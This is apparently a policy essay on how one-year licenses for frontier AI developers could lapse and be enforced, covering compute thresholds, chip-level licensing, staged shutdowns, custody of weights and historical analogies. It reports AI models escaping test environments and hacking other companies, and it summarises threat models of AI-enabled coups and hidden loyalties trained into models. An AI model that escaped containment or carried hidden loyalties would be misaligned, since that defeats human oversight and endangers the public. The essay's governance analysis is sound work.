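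Legislatures have given much longer terms to other industries that need expensive equipment. American reactors start with 40-year licenses, according to the Energy Information Administration, and broadcasters get up to eight years. Congress chose 40 years for economic and antitrust reasons, not because reactors wear out by then. A reactor license also covers one machine whose design the regulator has already studied, while a frontier developer's license would allow it to build systems that nobody has yet examined.

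Investors need long licenses mostly to be sure they can keep using a data center, while the public needs short ones mostly because the danger depends on what the developer trains and runs there. A legislature could therefore license the data center for ten or fifteen years and the training of frontier models for one year. Investors would still bear the risk that a developer lost its training license, but they would know from the start that they could lawfully use the chips for other work.

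## What should a developer lose when its license runs out?

A one-year training license needs a rule about what the developer must stop doing when it expires. A legislature could require it to stop any of four activities: training above a compute threshold, using large numbers of chips for any purpose, external deployment, or internal deployment. The published bills and plans contain thresholds and definitions for these activities, but none compares what a developer would lose by stopping each one, so the comparison in the table is an inference from how developers use their models.

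| What lapses | What stops that day | What continues | Who could check | Who suffers first | Effect on insiders who already hold a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training above a threshold | Large training runs | Use of every existing model | Regulators, from chip and power records | The developer and its investors | None |
| Large-scale compute | Anything that needs many chips | Work on small clusters | Cloud companies and inspectors | Customers and the developer | Limits how many copies they can run |
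| External deployment | Apps and paid access | Internal use, and any weights already published | Anyone with an account | Customers, including hospitals | None, and it may free chips for them |
| Internal deployment | Use by the company's own staff | Service to customers | Inspectors inside the company | The developer's engineers and safety testers | Makes their use illegal, but someone has to catch them |

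### Training above a threshold

Most American proposals put the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, called the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. It appears in the FRONTIER Act and in the Romney bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, S. 5616, 2024). ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes 10²⁵ instead. Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵, so ControlAI's plan would have required a license to train it, but the two bills would not have covered it.

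According to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, some American laws use fixed thresholds of compute or cost that legislators can change only by passing another statute. An annual renewal bill would at least give them a regular occasion to change the thresholds.

How a law counts operations matters almost as much as the limit it sets. Under the FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a model's total includes the original run plus any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification by the developer. Suppose a company's best model has already used 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Under this rule, if the company lost its authority to train above 10²⁶, it could not train that model any further. If the law counted each run separately, the company could keep training the model indefinitely, adding almost 10²⁶ operations in each run.

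The cumulative count is better when a license lapses, but under it a developer that found its model helping people build a weapon could not retrain the model to refuse. The law would need an exception for safety repairs, and an official would have to approve each repair, since a company could describe a lot of ordinary training as a safety repair.

A training run under way when the license expired would have to stop. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training, so stopping would waste hours of work rather than months, and the company could resume the run if the legislature renewed its license late. The company would also keep the half-trained model, which might already be better than anything it had released.

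Customers would notice little at first. A hospital could keep using the model to draft patient notes, although the model would slowly fall behind its competitors. Rivals with current licenses would gain time on the developer, but if the general permission lapsed for everyone, only developers abroad would gain it.

The training ban would not affect a model that the company has already finished, and it would free up chips to run that model. Producing a fragment of text takes about two operations per weight, a third of what training on one takes. A model with 400 billion weights therefore needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per fragment. Chips work less efficiently when generating text than when training. If a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training managed only a tenth of that, it would still produce 50 fragments a second, far faster than anyone reads. The 20,000 chips that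 had been training the next model could therefore run about 20,000 extra copies of the current one.

Executives who wanted to use those copies to break into a rival's network, or to do AI research hidden from outsiders, would be better equipped the day after the license lapsed than the day before.

### How fast a data center can break the rule

To enforce a training ban, officials need to know how long a forbidden run would take. S. 5616 would make owners report any data center with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. ControlAI would require a license for cloud companies and data centers above 10¹⁷. A chip like the one in the example has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵, so the Senate bill's threshold is roughly 100,000 chips and ControlAI's is roughly 100. Training might use 40% of that peak speed.

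The time a data center needs is

time = compute threshold ÷ (peak speed × share of peak in use).

A data center at the Senate bill's line of 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations at full use, and about 29 days at 40% use. A data center at ControlAI's line would need 100 million seconds, or about 3.2 years, to reach ControlAI's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, even at full use. The table gives the times at 40% use.

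| Peak speed, operations per second | Approximate number of chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ (ControlAI) | 100 | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 10²⁰ (S. 5616) | 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10²¹ | 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

An inspector who visited the 100,000-chip center every three months could easily find a model already finished. The reports that S. 5616 requires would not help much either, because they only have to include the location and the owner's name. After a lapse, regulators would need to check at least weekly how the company was using its chips, and every day at the largest centers.

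The Senate bill also counts only machines in the same place. A developer could split a run across four sites, each 10% below the reporting threshold, and not have to report any of them. If the sites worked together with no loss of speed, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eight days at 40% utilization. Slower links between sites would slow the run somewhat, but hardly enough to make splitting it pointless. The expiry of a license would have to apply to all the chips a developer was using for one run, wherever they were.

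ControlAI's threshold would cover small sites, and it would give officials years of warning about any single one. But a university department with a hundred good chips would also need a licensed data center.

Fines alone might not deter a developer. S. 5616 caps civil fines at $1 million a day, or $29 million for a 29-day run. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 100,000 chips for that long would cost about $139 million, so the fine would add roughly a fifth to the bill. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order and makes willful violations a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. A developer might still pay $290 million for 29 days of violations to gain a decisive lead over its competitors, but the risk of prison would presumably deter its executives more.

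### Losing the chips altogether

A legislature could go further and take away the developer's large-scale compute. This would stop forbidden training, but also most of the developer's other work, because it serves customers from the same kinds of data centers. A hospital that used the model would lose it as soon as the developer ran short of chips. Rivals would gain the developer's customers and perhaps its data centers, since the owners would want new tenants.

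A limit on chips would restrain insiders somewhat, depending on how low it was. By the same rough arithmetic as before, one chip supports about one busy copy of the model. Staff limited to fewer than 100 chips could run about 100 copies, which might be enough to attack a badly defended company but not to do the work of a large research department. A limit just below 100,000 chips would allow them almost 100,000 copies. The Senate bill's threshold is low enough to help find large training runs but far too high to contain people who already have a dangerous model.

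### Cutting off customers

If permission for external deployment lapsed, the company would have to shut its public app and turn off paid access. Anyone with an account could check whether it had. This makes external deployment the easiest of the four to enforce, but it is probably the worst one to choose on its own.

Customers would bear most of the immediate harm. Hospitals, banks and software firms build products around a particular model, and moving to another one means rewriting instructions and testing the results. If only one developer lost its license, its customers could move to a rival. If the general permission lapsed, every frontier model would become unavailable at once, and customers would have to use smaller models that needed no license.

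Insiders would keep their access and no longer have to share the chips with paying customers. The company would lose revenue, which matters over a year or two, but it could try to replace some of it by using the model privately, for instance to trade shares or write software to sell.

A law can miss internal use because of how it defines its terms, as S. 5616 does. In the bill, "deploy" means to release, sell or otherwise provide access to a model "outside the custody of the developer". A company that let only its own staff use its best model would not be deploying it, so it would not have to run the government's evaluation first. Officials could not prohibit that use, and the bill's prison term of up to ten years applies only to knowingly deploying a model they have prohibited.

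The gap may be even wider, because S. 5616 covers only models that are "accessible to users in the United States". Employees might count as users, but a company's lawyers could argue that the word means customers. If that reading held, a secret model would also escape the bill's rules on security and testing during development.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment also excludes use inside the company. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. That exception makes sense in ordinary times because outside testers need access. But if a lapsed license barred only deployment as the Act defines it, a developer could keep supplying the model to contractors and partner companies as long as they were helping to improve it.

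### Cutting off the company's own staff

A lapse would do most to restrain insiders if it covered internal deployment, which can also cause harm before any customer has seen a model. In July 2026, after a rogue OpenAI model carried out a hack, House members introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. When the sponsors of the planned SAFE AI Act released its outline that November, Representative Sara Jacobs complained in a statement from her office that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

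Several proposals from the second half of 2026 address internal use much more than S. 5616 did. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment, citing incidents with unreleased models. ARI's earlier blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would let the government go to court to halt either kind of deployment, or development itself. It would also require developers to tell the government confidentially how far they had automated their own research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill dated December 4, would require independent safety testing before companies used or deployed the systems it covers.

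A model that passed a test before internal use could stay in service for years while staff gave it more powerful tools and put it in charge of more of the company's research. A lapsed license would end that use on a fixed date, regardless of the test result.

Drafters deciding what a lapsed license should prohibit could borrow from the emergency orders in the U.S. House of Representatives bill. The bill's definition of "deploy" leaves out internal use, but its emergency section lets the Commerce Secretary suspend development, deployment or internal use. An order can apply to particular people or purposes. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers altered versions of the model and any later model trained largely on the original's outputs. Without that last rule, a company could have the forbidden model write training material for a successor and then use the successor.

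However, if the Secretary does nothing, these orders expire and the company gets its model back. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding that the danger is imminent.

A complete ban on internal use would also stop useful work. Staff use models to look for flaws in their own computer systems and to watch for misbehavior by other models, and engineers need to run a model to repair the service that customers are still using. A lapse should probably allow these tasks but bar the company from using models to build or improve AI, which could extend its lead during the lapse. Employees could get around this by signing up as ordinary customers, so the rule would have to cover what they did with the model, whichever login they used. The customer version would at least come with its usual safeguards and records.

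Compliance is hard to check because a chip running the model for a researcher who is designing the next one looks from the outside much like a chip running it for a hospital. Inspectors would need the company's access records, and someone other than the people under suspicion would have to keep them, because a few engineers with full control of the machines might alter them. Those engineers might also copy the weights to a single server, which is enough to run the model.

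Even so, making the use illegal has some value even if detection is imperfect. Large-scale misuse needs help from people who run the data centers, pay the bills and read the security alerts. Before the license lapses, they have no particular reason to question an executive's secret project. Afterwards, they would know that any such project was illegal, and some would report it or refuse to help.

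### Making cloud companies enforce the lapse

A regulator could leave part of the enforcement to the companies that own the chips. A cloud company knows which customers have reserved thousands of chips, and it can cancel a developer's reservation on the day the license ends, even if the developer refuses to cooperate.

S. 5616 would require cloud companies and chip sellers to identify only their foreign customers, recording details such as the customer's name and owners and where the product will be used. An American developer whose license had lapsed would face no such check. ControlAI's compute license would require cloud companies and data centers to know their customers, not just foreign ones, and to track their hardware.

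Belfield would give developers access to large concentrations of the newest chips only if they obeyed the rules. Data centers would send auditors anonymized reports of how their chips were being used, and inspectors might eventually visit. Belfield thinks officials should halt any large run that broke the rules and could punish the data center as well as the developer.

An auditor can check the reports by sending a mathematical problem to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the company's secrets but means the test works best on chips that are supposed to be idle. If the company could keep serving customers during a lapse, a busy chip would not prove that there was an undeclared run, because it might be serving those customers.

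Cloud companies also have conflicting interests in cutting off a developer. Google trains its models in its own data centers, so it would have to cut itself off. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, as Amazon is in Anthropic, and each would lose rent while its shares lost value. Yet these companies also build competing models, and a developer would reasonably worry that a rival could interrupt its work by misreading the date its license expires. A regulator should therefore order the cutoff itself and have its own inspectors confirm that the cloud company complied.

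Congress would probably need to pass a law for any of this. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* considers whether a president could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to allocate chips only to developers that met licensing conditions. It concludes that this is possible in theory but would be a more aggressive use of the Act than any before. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Congress also has to keep renewing the Act. Four of its original seven parts have lapsed, and the version LawAI examined was due to expire in September 2025.

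### Chips that need a fresh license

Engineers have proposed building the expiry into the chip, which would stop working unless someone renewed its permission. This would resemble the Mutiny Act more closely than any other kind of enforcement would, because officials would not have to find the company and make it stop.

The scheme that O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call offline licensing uses a cryptographic key as a temporary password for a set amount of work. It would run roughly like this:

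1. The license issuer writes a short digital file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number for the license and the amount of work it allows. The issuer signs the file with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has stored in memory that the owner can't change.
3. The chip rejects a license meant for another chip, or an old one that the owner is trying to reuse.
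4. A meter on the chip counts its work, for example in clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a processor).
5. When the count reaches the limit, the chip shuts down or slows until the owner loads a new license.

If a license limits how much work a chip can do, the chip can keep running after the company's legal permission ends, until it has used up that work. Suppose the issuer gives 100,000 chips enough for 29 days of training, and the company's permission lapses the day after the chips load their licenses. The company could still do almost 10²⁶ operations, nearly enough for a whole forbidden training run. If each license held one day's work, the chips could do at most 3.5 × 10²⁴ more operations, or 3.5% of the threshold, but the issuer would have to send out 100,000 licenses a day for that one data center. O'Gara and colleagues leave the right amount of work per license as a question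 for research.

A more elaborate design would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this processor could require a current license only for certain computations, such as those above a compute threshold. In principle, a lapse would then stop large training runs while the same chips kept serving hospitals. The processor would also need regular software updates, perhaps every three months, and would block the chip if they did not arrive. If a regulator enforced a lapse only by withholding those updates, a 100,000-chip data center could complete about three forbidden runs before the chips stopped. The paper proposes making the time between updates adjustable.

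Some of the technology needed to license AI chips already exists. Many personal computers check a digital signature on their basic software before they start, and Intel has used licenses commercially to unlock certain functions of its processors. But O'Gara and colleagues described research on licensing AI chips as being at an early stage. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design can work, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

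The hardest problem is that the chip's owner is its most likely attacker. Chip security usually protects the owner from other people, but here the owner would be a rich company with the hardware in its own building, plenty of time, and a strong motive to open it. Petrie and colleagues propose a case that would erase the chip's secret keys if anyone tampered with it, and perhaps destroy the chip too.

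As of December 2026, no manufacturer appears to sell AI chips with either system, and the chips now going into data centers will last for years. If equipped chips became standard in 2028 and companies kept the last older chips for six years, unlicensed computing would remain possible until the end of 2033. A legislature that wanted expiring licenses next year would have to rely on cloud companies and inspectors to enforce them.

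Requiring chips to have permission to run also creates a central off-switch. Whoever controlled the secret signing key could stop every data center that depended on it, with or without a legislature's vote. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with so much control could obstruct lawful business or restrict personal freedom. A failure of the issuer's computers could also stop the chips. If licenses lasted a day, all the busy chips would stop within about a day of the failure, including those serving hospitals. Month-long licenses would give engineers time to fix the fault, but they would also let a company finish most of a forbidden run after a lapse.

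If the signing key were split so that three of five keyholders had to approve each license, no single official could switch off the chips, and a thief would have to steal three keys to forge a license. Petrie and colleagues similarly imagine a group of states setting the rules together, and discuss a category of work that the rules could never block. A lapse could also restrict the connections between servers, which large training runs depend on, rather than the chips themselves. A single server can hold a finished model and answer questions with it, so this would protect customers, but it would do little about insiders, who could run the model on one server after another.

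### A lapse in stages

A license could end in stages. The activities that add most to the company's power would stop first, and the ones that outsiders depend on would stop last. The schedule in the table is illustrative and does not come from a published plan. It assumes the company knew the expiry date a year in advance.

| Time after the license ends | What must stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
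| Same day | Training above the threshold, staff use of models to build or improve AI, and sales to new customers | Existing customers' service, safety testing and security work |
| 2 days | Use of any chips beyond those needed for the permitted work | Metered use of the remaining chips |
| 90 days | Service to ordinary customers | Service to hospitals, emergency services and utilities |
| 180 days | All remaining outside service | Only the work that custody duties require |

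The limit for disconnecting chips is two days because a company with a million of them could finish a forbidden run in 2.9 days. Cloud companies could prepare the cutoff in advance, and inspectors would have to be on site when the license ended. For a company with only 100,000 chips, a limit of a week or two would probably be safe.

The run-off periods for customers are guesses. Three months may be enough for a software company to switch models, while a hospital has to test a replacement on real cases and train its staff. If all developers lost their licenses at once, even six months might be too short, because customers would have to redesign their products for less capable models. A legislature could allow more time in that case, or renew the permission late and end the run-off.

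During a long run-off, the company could also set up a subsidiary, call it a customer and sell it enough access to continue the research that its own staff had to stop. To prevent this, the law could limit each customer to its average use over the three months before the lapse, and treat affiliates as part of the company, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders do. Hospitals that needed more access could ask for it, but the regulator would have to verify that the applicants were hospitals.

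The statute should fix the length of each stage rather than let an agency extend it. With a one-year license, a single six-month extension would prolong the run-off until the next license would have ended.

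## What would it mean to end discipline but not existence?

A lapse in stages forbids the company from doing certain things, so someone has to check that it obeys. Parliament did not have to inspect the regiments in 1698, because the Crown could not supply lawful courts-martial for itself. To gain the same kind of hold over a frontier developer, a legislature would need to find some state support that the company can't do without, and end it on a set date while the company kept its buildings, staff and weights. No one appears to have published a plan for finding such support, so most of the comparison has to be inferred.

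### What a developer needs from the state

Officers in 1689 wanted the law's help to stop soldiers from leaving. AI engineers can generally resign when they like, and their employers use salaries and shares to keep them. But developers need the law to stop people from taking the weights with them. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, someone who steals a trade secret can go to prison for up to ten years, and the company can also sue.

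A deserter made the army one man smaller, but if the protection of model weights lapsed along with the license and an engineer sold them to a rival, the company and the rival would both have the model. The protection of weights should therefore be permanent.

The lapse would still weaken the company's control over its staff in a more useful way, by making it legally safer for them to report secret projects. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer could use this immunity to report a project that the lapse had made illegal, but not a dangerous project that was still legal.

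Protection from lawsuits is a better candidate, because only the state can grant it. Ball (2025) proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies licensed by a government commission. Each body would set safety and security standards and audit the developers it certified once a year. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims (civil suits for injury or loss) over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. A developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could also withdraw the protection if the developer broke the standards.

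Ball compares AI to the telephone. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and AI can be misused in even more ways. Ball also worries that a single bad court ruling could disrupt the American industry. The shield would cover only misuse by others, so a developer whose model escaped from a test and started defrauding people could still face a claim.

The proposal resembles the army arrangement in one respect, because a developer that lost its certificate would lose a legal privilege but remain in business. Ball's certificates depend on passing audits rather than a vote, so a legislature would have to add the expiry date.

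For a developer with $5 billion in revenue and a 2% chance each year of losing a $20 billion misuse case, Ball's shield would be worth an average of $400 million a year, or 8% of revenue, and more if the developer's lenders feared bankruptcy. That is enough to make most boards want renewal. The threat of losing the shield would do much less to restrain executives who expected their model to give them a decisive advantage within months, since a lawsuit can take years. Developers have also built every frontier model so far without the shield, whereas William III could not run a wartime army for long without courts-martial.

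The legislature would have to grant the shield before it could threaten to take it away, so its leverage would depend on first preventing victims of misuse from suing certified developers. It would also need to decide whether liability depends on the date of release or the date of misuse. If a hacker misuses a model in March, a month after the developer's certificate lapsed, the developer should be open to a claim even if it released the model in January. It would then have a reason to shut the service down when its certificate lapsed. A developer that had published its weights could not do that, and would face claims over copies it no longer controlled.

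Security clearances and government contracts are easy to withdraw but give little leverage. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if the department paid the full amount in one year, it would add only 4% to a company's $5 billion in revenue. A lapse that ended clearances would also make model weights easier to steal, because staff would lose access to secret intelligence about foreign hackers that helps them protect the weights.

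That leaves legal authority to run models at scale. The chips would work without it, but large projects rely on the courts to enforce long contracts for chips, electricity and loans. In California, a building contractor without a license can't sue a customer for payment, even for good work, and the customer can sue to recover money already paid. An AI law could treat an unlicensed developer the same way, and could stop cloud companies from suing over unpaid bills for forbidden work.

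This may be the closest an AI law could come to the expiry of the Mutiny Act, since judges would only have to refuse to help the developer. Banks and suppliers would become nervous well before the expiry date. But it would be weak against a developer with cash. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost about $86 million for 90 days, which a large company could pay in advance. A company that owned its data center would need even less help from the courts.

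### Why software doesn't need courts-martial

Courts-martial mattered because the king's orders had to pass through thousands of people, any of whom might refuse or desert. Copies of a model don't stop working when a statute expires. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and models sometimes disobey, but whoever controls the training can try to remove the refusals.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some coups failed because too many refused. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group would need little human help. Leaders might replace staff with openly loyal AI systems. Someone might also train a hidden loyalty into a model, which could pass it on when it helped to build its successor. Or a few people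 might keep exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. Davidson and colleagues worry that heads of government, as well as company executives, could seize power in these ways.

A simple model shows why the number of people matters. If a plot needs the help of n people, and each independently refuses and reports it with probability p, the chance that nobody does is

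(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each person has a 5% chance of refusing while the project is legal, and a 10% chance once the license has lapsed.

| People the plot needs | Chance nobody refuses while it is legal | Chance nobody refuses after the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% |
| 3 | 86% | 73% |

A plot that needs a hundred people will probably fail whether or not it is illegal. With ten, making the project illegal cuts the plotters' chances by 25 percentage points, but with three the cut is only 13 points. Real people don't decide independently. Plotters can recruit their friends, which improves their chances, but one refusal can encourage others. The percentages are guesses, but it seems right that making a project illegal does less to stop it as a company automates more of its work.

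Developers still need people. Technicians replace broken chips, utilities supply the power, and anyone who wanted to take over a country would still have to deal with its soldiers and police. Davidson and colleagues describe what could happen as AI replaces more of these people. An expiring license would therefore probably restrain insiders more if a legislature introduced it before companies had automated their research and security.

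The law could also preserve some of the dependence on people by requiring staff from separate teams to approve any large internal job, with a record sent straight to the regulator. Davidson and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, having independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest capabilities.

These safeguards have to continue when the license lapses. An army was less useful to its general once the troops no longer feared punishment, but an AI company's models would be easier for an executive to misuse if the company stopped keeping access records or checking the models. The legislature should therefore end the company's authority to expand but keep the safeguards in force.

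### Institutions that outlived their powers

In 1754 the East India Company obtained its own Mutiny Act from Parliament to discipline the soldiers of its private army in India. By the early 1800s the company traded in India and governed much of it, under a charter that Parliament renewed for about twenty years at a time. In the Charter Act of 1813, Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India, except in tea, but let it keep its monopoly on trade with China. In the Charter Act of 1833, Parliament required the company to stop trading altogether.

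The company went on governing India for another quarter of a century, with an army of roughly 200,000 men. Parliament guaranteed its shareholders £630,000 a year, a 10.5% dividend on £6 million of stock, and charged it to Indian taxpayers. The Crown took over the government only in 1858, after a rebellion that began among the company's troops. The company lasted until 1874.

Parliament had taken away the business that rival merchants wanted to enter, and left the company its soldiers. It had some reason to leave them, since a government board in London already supervised the company and the state had no administration ready to replace it. A modern legislature could make a similar mistake by ending an AI developer's sales to the public, which competitors would welcome, while letting the developer keep its best models for internal use. If government departments had come to depend on those models,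 lawmakers would also find them harder to take away.

A more orderly example is the US Export-Import Bank, a government corporation that lends money to foreign buyers of American goods and guarantees other lenders' loans to them. Its authority lapsed in July 2015, and it was inoperative until December, according to *Support for the Export-Import Bank*, a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants the bank renewed for ten years.

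The US Export-Import Bank faces another expiry on December 31, 2026. If it expires, the bank generally could not approve new deals but could manage its existing ones as part of "an orderly liquidation" (Congressional Research Service, *Export-Import Bank*, 2026). One Senate bill would give it ten more years. As of December 1, Congress still had to choose between extending the bank's work and closing it (Fitzgerald, *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline*, 2026).

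This is a run-off, which suits a bank because loans end. The bank had $34.8 billion at stake in its existing deals in fiscal year 2025, about four times the $8.7 billion it approved that year. If it made no new loans, it would shrink as borrowers repaid the old ones. A model's weights, by contrast, do not expire. Left alone, they would be as capable after five years as on the first day, although other companies' models would probably have overtaken them.

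The bank also recovered slowly after Congress renewed it. Its board needs three members to vote on deals, and it had too few from July 2015 until May 2019. During that time, staff could approve only transactions below $10 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bank's fees and other income fell short of its costs in every fiscal year from 2018 to 2025, which the bank blamed on the missing board members. In 2019 Congress created a temporary board that takes over if the regular board has too few members for 120 days. An AI licensing commission would need a similar backup, or empty seats could keep a developer shut for years after the legislature had voted to renew.

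The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they told the government or one another about hacking threats. Congress let the Act expire on September 30, 2025, then revived it on November 12 until the end of January, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* During the lapse, companies could still share this information, but without the Act's protection.

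Companies could still share information during those six weeks, but anything new they shared was unprotected. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) told clients that what they had shared before the expiry remained protected. Congress has since kept the Act in force with short extensions, the latest running until December 11, 2026. Banks and utilities want an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

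In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share such information, said he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share, or from sharing more. This is one man's impression, mostly of a period when short extensions were in force, so it is limited evidence about a complete lapse. A long lapse might have had more effect.

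Even so, it is a bad sign for anyone hoping to control developers mainly through a liability shield. Newcomers may hold back without one, while established companies with good lawyers may carry on. They may also expect to get the protection back for the missing period. Roll Call reports that one of the bills to renew the sharing law would have made its protections retroactive. If an AI law allowed that, a developer could ignore a short lapse and count on Congress to restore its protection afterward. The law should bar retroactive protection for misuse during a lapse, although a later Congress could repeal that bar.

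### Guarding the weights after the license ends

A developer with a lapsed license would still hold weights that a hostile government might want to steal. If the license had been its only legal basis for holding them, the company would be breaking the law just by keeping them. It might rush to move them abroad, or sell them to whoever still had a license.

Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem because spent fuel remains dangerous after a reactor closes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 50.51 Continuation of license* extends a permanently closed reactor's license past its expiry date to cover ownership and possession. The owner must keep the plant and its spent fuel safe until the commission ends the license in writing. The commission kept the rule in its newer reactor regulations, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 53.1405*.

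The rule for plutonium and enriched uranium fits model weights more closely, because someone could steal these materials and use them in a weapon. The duties in eCFR's *§ 70.38 Expiration and termination of licenses and decommissioning of sites* translate fairly well into custody duties for a developer. The right-hand column of the table is inferred.

| Nuclear license holder after expiry | Frontier developer after a lapse |
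|---|---|
| May possess the material until the regulator ends the license in writing | May keep the weights, with no right to train them further |
| May handle it only for decommissioning | May run the model only for permitted run-off service, security work and official investigations |
| Must control entry to restricted areas | Must control who enters the building and who can log in |
| Must notify the regulator within 60 days, then start decommissioning or submit a plan within 12 months | Must give the regulator a list of every copy before the license ends |
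| Must keep money set aside for the cleanup | Must have paid for a bond (a financial guarantee) when it got the license |
| Is released after disposing of the material, dealing with contamination and handing over records | Is released after renewal, transfer to a licensed company or deletion of every copy |

The list of copies has to come much sooner than the nuclear notice, because a company could copy an 800-gigabyte model in minutes. Nuclear accounting is also a poor guide, because an inspector can detect stolen plutonium by weighing what remains, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original untouched. Inspectors would have to look at who had access to the weights and how much data left the building.

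A lapse makes the second check easier. The 20,000 copies of a model in the earlier example would send customers about a million fragments of text a second, or 4 megabytes at four bytes each. A thief who could use all of that capacity would take 2.3 days to send out 800 gigabytes. After the run-off, the company would have no customers and might need only 10 kilobytes a second for security reports. At that rate, the theft would take two and a half years. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data in this way. The site would also need guards and searches, because such a limit would not stop someone from walking out with a drive.

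Keeping the weights in custody has advantages over ordering the company to delete them. Deletion would be cheap and, if it worked, would remove the need for guards, but an inspector can't easily prove that nobody kept a copy. Investigators might also need the model to find out what it had been doing. Because deletion is permanent, legislators would be very reluctant to refuse renewal if that meant destroying something that cost billions of dollars to make. With custody, they could refuse and reverse the decision a few months later. It might still be right to delete the weights after the investigation if the model had a hidden loyalty or nobody could use it safely.

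The main weakness of custody is that it leaves the weights with the people the lapse is supposed to restrain. Unlike a reactor's owner, who has little use for spent fuel, an AI executive might have a great deal of use for a frontier model. The company could encrypt the stored weights and split the key between itself, the regulator and a court. Any two could unlock the weights together, so neither the company nor the regulator could run the model alone. This works only for the copies on the list, so inspectors would have to track copies throughout the license rather than start on the last day.

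Officials could instead take the weights away. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 50.101 Retaking possession of special nuclear material* lets the agency immediately retake all of a holder's weapons-usable and other special nuclear material when it revokes a license. Its *§ 50.102 Commission order for operation after revocation* also lets it have a plant seized and run if the public needs the plant to keep operating, provided the owner gets just compensation. Congress put that power into law in 1954, according to GovInfo's copy of the statute.

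A government could use the same approach to keep a hospital's AI service running after a developer loses its license. But a seized frontier model, unlike a seized reactor, could give officials the capabilities that Davidson and colleagues fear in the hands of a head of government. The law should limit a seized model to named services and require the legislature's consent for any other use.

Somebody also has to pay for the guards, and a company that has lost its license is losing revenue and probably staff. If custody needed 50 guards and security engineers at an average of $400,000 a year each, two years would cost $40 million. A healthy developer could easily pay that, but a bankrupt one might not be able to, so the law should require the bond at the start.

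If the company went bankrupt, its creditors would want to sell the weights, which might be its most valuable asset. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon sites containing toxic waste oil in violation of state safety laws. An AI statute should similarly require whoever takes over the company to carry out the custody duties, and allow a sale of the weights only to a buyer with a current license. If the permission had lapsed for the whole industry, no such buyer would exist, and the bond would have to pay for the guards until the legislature renewed the permission or ordered the weights deleted.

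## Whose legislature should vote on renewal?

When Parliament let the Mutiny Act expire in 1698, it could expect officers in England to stop holding courts-martial, because English judges followed its statutes. A frontier developer may have its headquarters in California, its chips in Texas and the Persian Gulf, and customers almost everywhere. Several legislatures could claim a vote on its license, but a refusal would restrain the company only if it came from a legislature that controlled something the company needed. No published plan appears to compare legislatures by what they control, so the table is mostly inference.

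| Who votes | What it could withhold | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Training, sales and internal use by American companies, and exports of chips | Very little lawfully |
| State where the developer is based | Work done in the state and sales to its residents | Train and sell elsewhere |
| Country hosting data centers | Electricity and chips at those sites | Copy the weights to another country |
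| Country whose people use the models | Its own market | Train, use models internally and sell elsewhere |
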